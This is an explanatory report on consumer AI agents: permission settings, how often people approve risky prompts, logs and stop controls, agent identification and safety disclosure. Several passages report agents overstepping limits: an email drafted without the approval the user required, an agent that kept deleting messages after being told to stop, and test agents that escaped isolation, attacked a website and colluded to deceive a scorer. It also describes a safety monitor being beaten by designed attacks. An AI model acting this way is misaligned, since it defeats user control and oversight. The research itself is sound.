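Permissions limit what an agent can do whichever model it uses, provided that the software enforces them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five products in May and June 2026 to see what users could control:

- **The ChatGPT chatbot** asked for approval every time an action needed permission, and users couldn't approve anything in advance.
- **ChatGPT's agent mode**, which operates a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail freely, although the ordinary chatbot needed permission.
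- **The Claude chatbot** let users mark an action as "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and the software had recorded that no approval was necessary.
- **Claude Cowork**, an agent for desktop computers, had no way to withdraw access to a folder. Old sessions kept the access when the user reopened them.
- **Codex**, OpenAI's programming agent, had a clear setting for automatic review, which was off by default. Users had to apply it to all tools or none.

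Claude's hidden approval is the most troubling of these, because a user who picks "Needs approval" will assume nothing happens without their approval. The draft was harmless because the agent did not send it.

The evidence on agent mode is less clear. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, reports that agent mode asks the user before sensitive steps such as checkout. If both accounts are right, the user gets a confirmation step that OpenAI designed but cannot change when it appears.

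Companies change these products often, so some details may be out of date. Michael and Roesner didn't test phone assistants or dedicated devices, where a small screen or none leaves less room for settings.

### Do people read confirmation steps?

The largest experiment on whether people stop an agent's dangerous actions suggests that most don't, at least when the agent asks for permission often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

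Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which a separate program reviews each action instead of the user, on the commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People caught only six that auto mode let through, so both checks together would have blocked 943 and missed 110.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because customers who don't have to approve each step can let its agent run longer.

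Its figures from ordinary use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless, but reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole job. People object when the question is about what they want, which supports asking fewer and larger questions. Gemini's approach to booking a taxi, with a plan at the start and one tap at the end, looks sensible on this evidence.

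Programmers may be unusual, and approving a command is unlike approving a lounge pass. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in one day, covering email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The job required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the request, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Yan compared three designs:

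| How the participant controlled the agent | Share of overreach prompts that participants approved |
|---|---|
| Approved or denied every action | 40% |
| Decided only on actions that an AI model referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach | 46% |
| Wrote rules in advance, then decided on whatever the rules left open | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules got the weakest protection. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they made most decisions only when the agent was about to act, and then they usually agreed.

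The 67% partly reflects who saw the prompts, because people who had chosen "never" had no chance to refuse later. But of all overreach actions, including those the rules blocked, people who had written rules still let 60% through, compared with 40% for people who decided on every action. Perhaps having written rules made them trust the prompts more, though the study can't show that.

Most people in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which was reasonable because few users would mind. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 12 let it read private messages, which is harder to defend. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the first round of random assignment, and the study didn't involve anyone's real money or messages. Participants in all three groups said they felt highly in control, so user satisfaction doesn't prove that a company's confirmation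 steps work.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examined how software practitioners make permission decisions and concluded that they may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do.

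*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested 36 people on programming tasks with an agent. They readily spotted output that visibly failed, but often missed silent defects while remaining confident. A taxi booked to the wrong branch of a hotel chain is a silent defect, because the confirmation screen looks normal.

Better prompts might help. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user can undo an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that links each request to what the agent has already done, so the user sees the combined effect.

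Anthropic has instead moved most of the checking away from the user. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. People who had already chosen another default in Claude Code could keep it. By Anthropic's figures, this makes users safer, but Anthropic now supplies both the agent and the check on it. Even after Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of synthetic attacks designed to beat it in a test by an outside firm, Apollo Research.

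### Logs and stop controls

If a taxi goes to the wrong address, a log can show whether the user gave the wrong one, the model transcribed it incorrectly or the taxi app processed the request incorrectly. The company that might be at fault usually holds that log. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents showed users a detailed trace of their actions and six gave a summary. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only told users when they reached a limit.

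Keeping less data protects privacy but can make mistakes harder to investigate. Apple says its Private Cloud Compute servers don't store personal data, so a customer who disputes what Siri did there can't ask Apple to look it up. A log that stays on the user's phone would avoid most of this conflict.

Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to be paused or stopped. The researchers found none for four agents that could work on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Users of two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, couldn't easily intervene once a task had begun.

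Cutting off an agent's access is more reliable than telling it to stop. Yan recounts a case, apparently that of Meta's Summer Yue, in which an open-source agent told to "confirm before acting" began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A button that disconnects the agent from the inbox works even if the model ignores instructions, though it can't restore messages the agent has already deleted.

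### How a website recognises an agent

Amazon complained that Muse entered its shop without identifying itself as an agent. There are three main ways to identify an agent to a website.

**A name in the request.** Every browser sends a short text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the program. An agent's maker can easily put the agent's name there, but anyone can copy the name, and an agent can just as easily present itself as Google's Chrome browser.

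An agent's maker publishes a list of the internet addresses its agents use, and the website checks each visit against the list. An address is hard to fake, but the check works only if the agent runs on the maker's servers. Comet requests pages from the customer's computer, so its visits and the customer's come from the same address.

An agent can identify itself to a website by signing its requests. The maker keeps a secret cryptographic key and publishes a matching public one. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. An impostor without the secret key can't produce a valid signature. The method is awkward for an agent that runs on customers' computers, because a determined customer could copy the key.

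When Staufer and colleagues stopped collecting data at the end of 2025, only seven of the 30 agents they studied published both a stable name and their IP addresses. Six used Chrome-like names and home or local IP addresses. Browser Use advertised that its agent browsed "like a human". Only ChatGPT's agent signed its requests, using a standard called HTTP Message Signatures.

Larger schemes build on the same idea. In 2025 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, which sets out how an agent's maker should publish its key so that any website can find it. That October, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses signed requests and can also give the shop information about the customer and the payment. The added information matters because a signature alone shows whose agent is visiting but not whether the customer approved the purchase.

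Makers have less reason to identify their agents while shops are free to refuse any they recognise.

### What companies publish about safety

Users and regulators can't compare the hooks for limiting, recording and stopping agents if companies don't describe them. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of information on each agent's safety, evaluation and social impact, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Information was missing most often for agents that businesses use to automate work (66%) and browser agents (60%), and less often for chat agents (44%).

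Only four of the 30 agents had their own safety reports: ChatGPT's agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The others had at most a report on the underlying model, which leaves out much of what can go wrong once a company adds tools, memory and permissions. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 agents, and the researchers found no information on outside testing for 23. Developers published capability scores for nine.

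Claude Code was the only agent with all eight entries filled in. Manus and the agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI each had one filled in.

An empty entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing. The researchers used public documents and did not test the agents, and they may have missed material in languages other than English and Chinese. They gave the companies four weeks to make corrections, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The survey predates Muse and Siri AI, so it can't show whether the newest consumer agents are better documented.

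Gray Swan's tracker fills part of the gap, but it tests models in Gray Swan's own scenarios. It would not show whether a phone maker had added strong confirmation steps to a poor model or weak ones to a good model.

### A few companies in control

People who see some use in concentration argue that a regulator can do more with a handful of platforms than with thousands of small agents. Under the EU's decision on Android, for example, one order to Google will change phones from many manufacturers. Platforms can also fix problems quickly. Meta could suspend sharing in Muse for everyone at once, and Anthropic's new default replaces a weak check for people who would never have looked for the setting.

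The disclosure figures give this view some support. Staufer and colleagues found the most thorough safety reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. But large companies aren't always open, and these four also face more scrutiny than others.

There is less evidence that users would benefit from a single page of rules on a phone, covering every app, though it sounds simpler than separate settings for each agent. When Yan gave people almost exactly that, they approved more overreach than people who had no rules.

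Critics of concentration worry that a few companies will set agents' behaviour to suit themselves. The best direct evidence is still Bain's finding that Alexa favoured Amazon's own brand. Evidence on current agents mostly shows that companies have the opportunity to do this, because the supplier decides when its agent asks for approval and which products it puts forward. No published study has measured how often the agents built into phones favour their suppliers' services. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 30.7% on Gray Swan's test of dark patterns, or manipulative tactics, but that test covers the model's conduct in general.

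There is more evidence that faults can spread. Almost all the agents in the 2025 survey relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so Staufer and colleagues warn that a price rise, an outage or a decline in safety at one supplier could affect many products at once. Agents from one supplier can also go wrong together. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board while looking for ways to deceive the scoring program, Faisal reports.

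Spreading agents across more apps and devices would not solve this if they all used the same three families of models. The 30 agents came from many companies but still had that weakness, and Siri now shares a supplier with its main rival. Using a wider variety of models would help more, especially since no model leads every test. If one model were the default everywhere, everyone would be exposed to its weaknesses, such as cheating or vulnerability to prompt injection.

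Most agents use models from three families, which makes testing easier. Having a small number of platforms also makes checks easier for regulators, but only if they can see what the platforms' agents do. More than half of the safety information is missing, so regulators would often have to take a company's word that its agent was following the rule.
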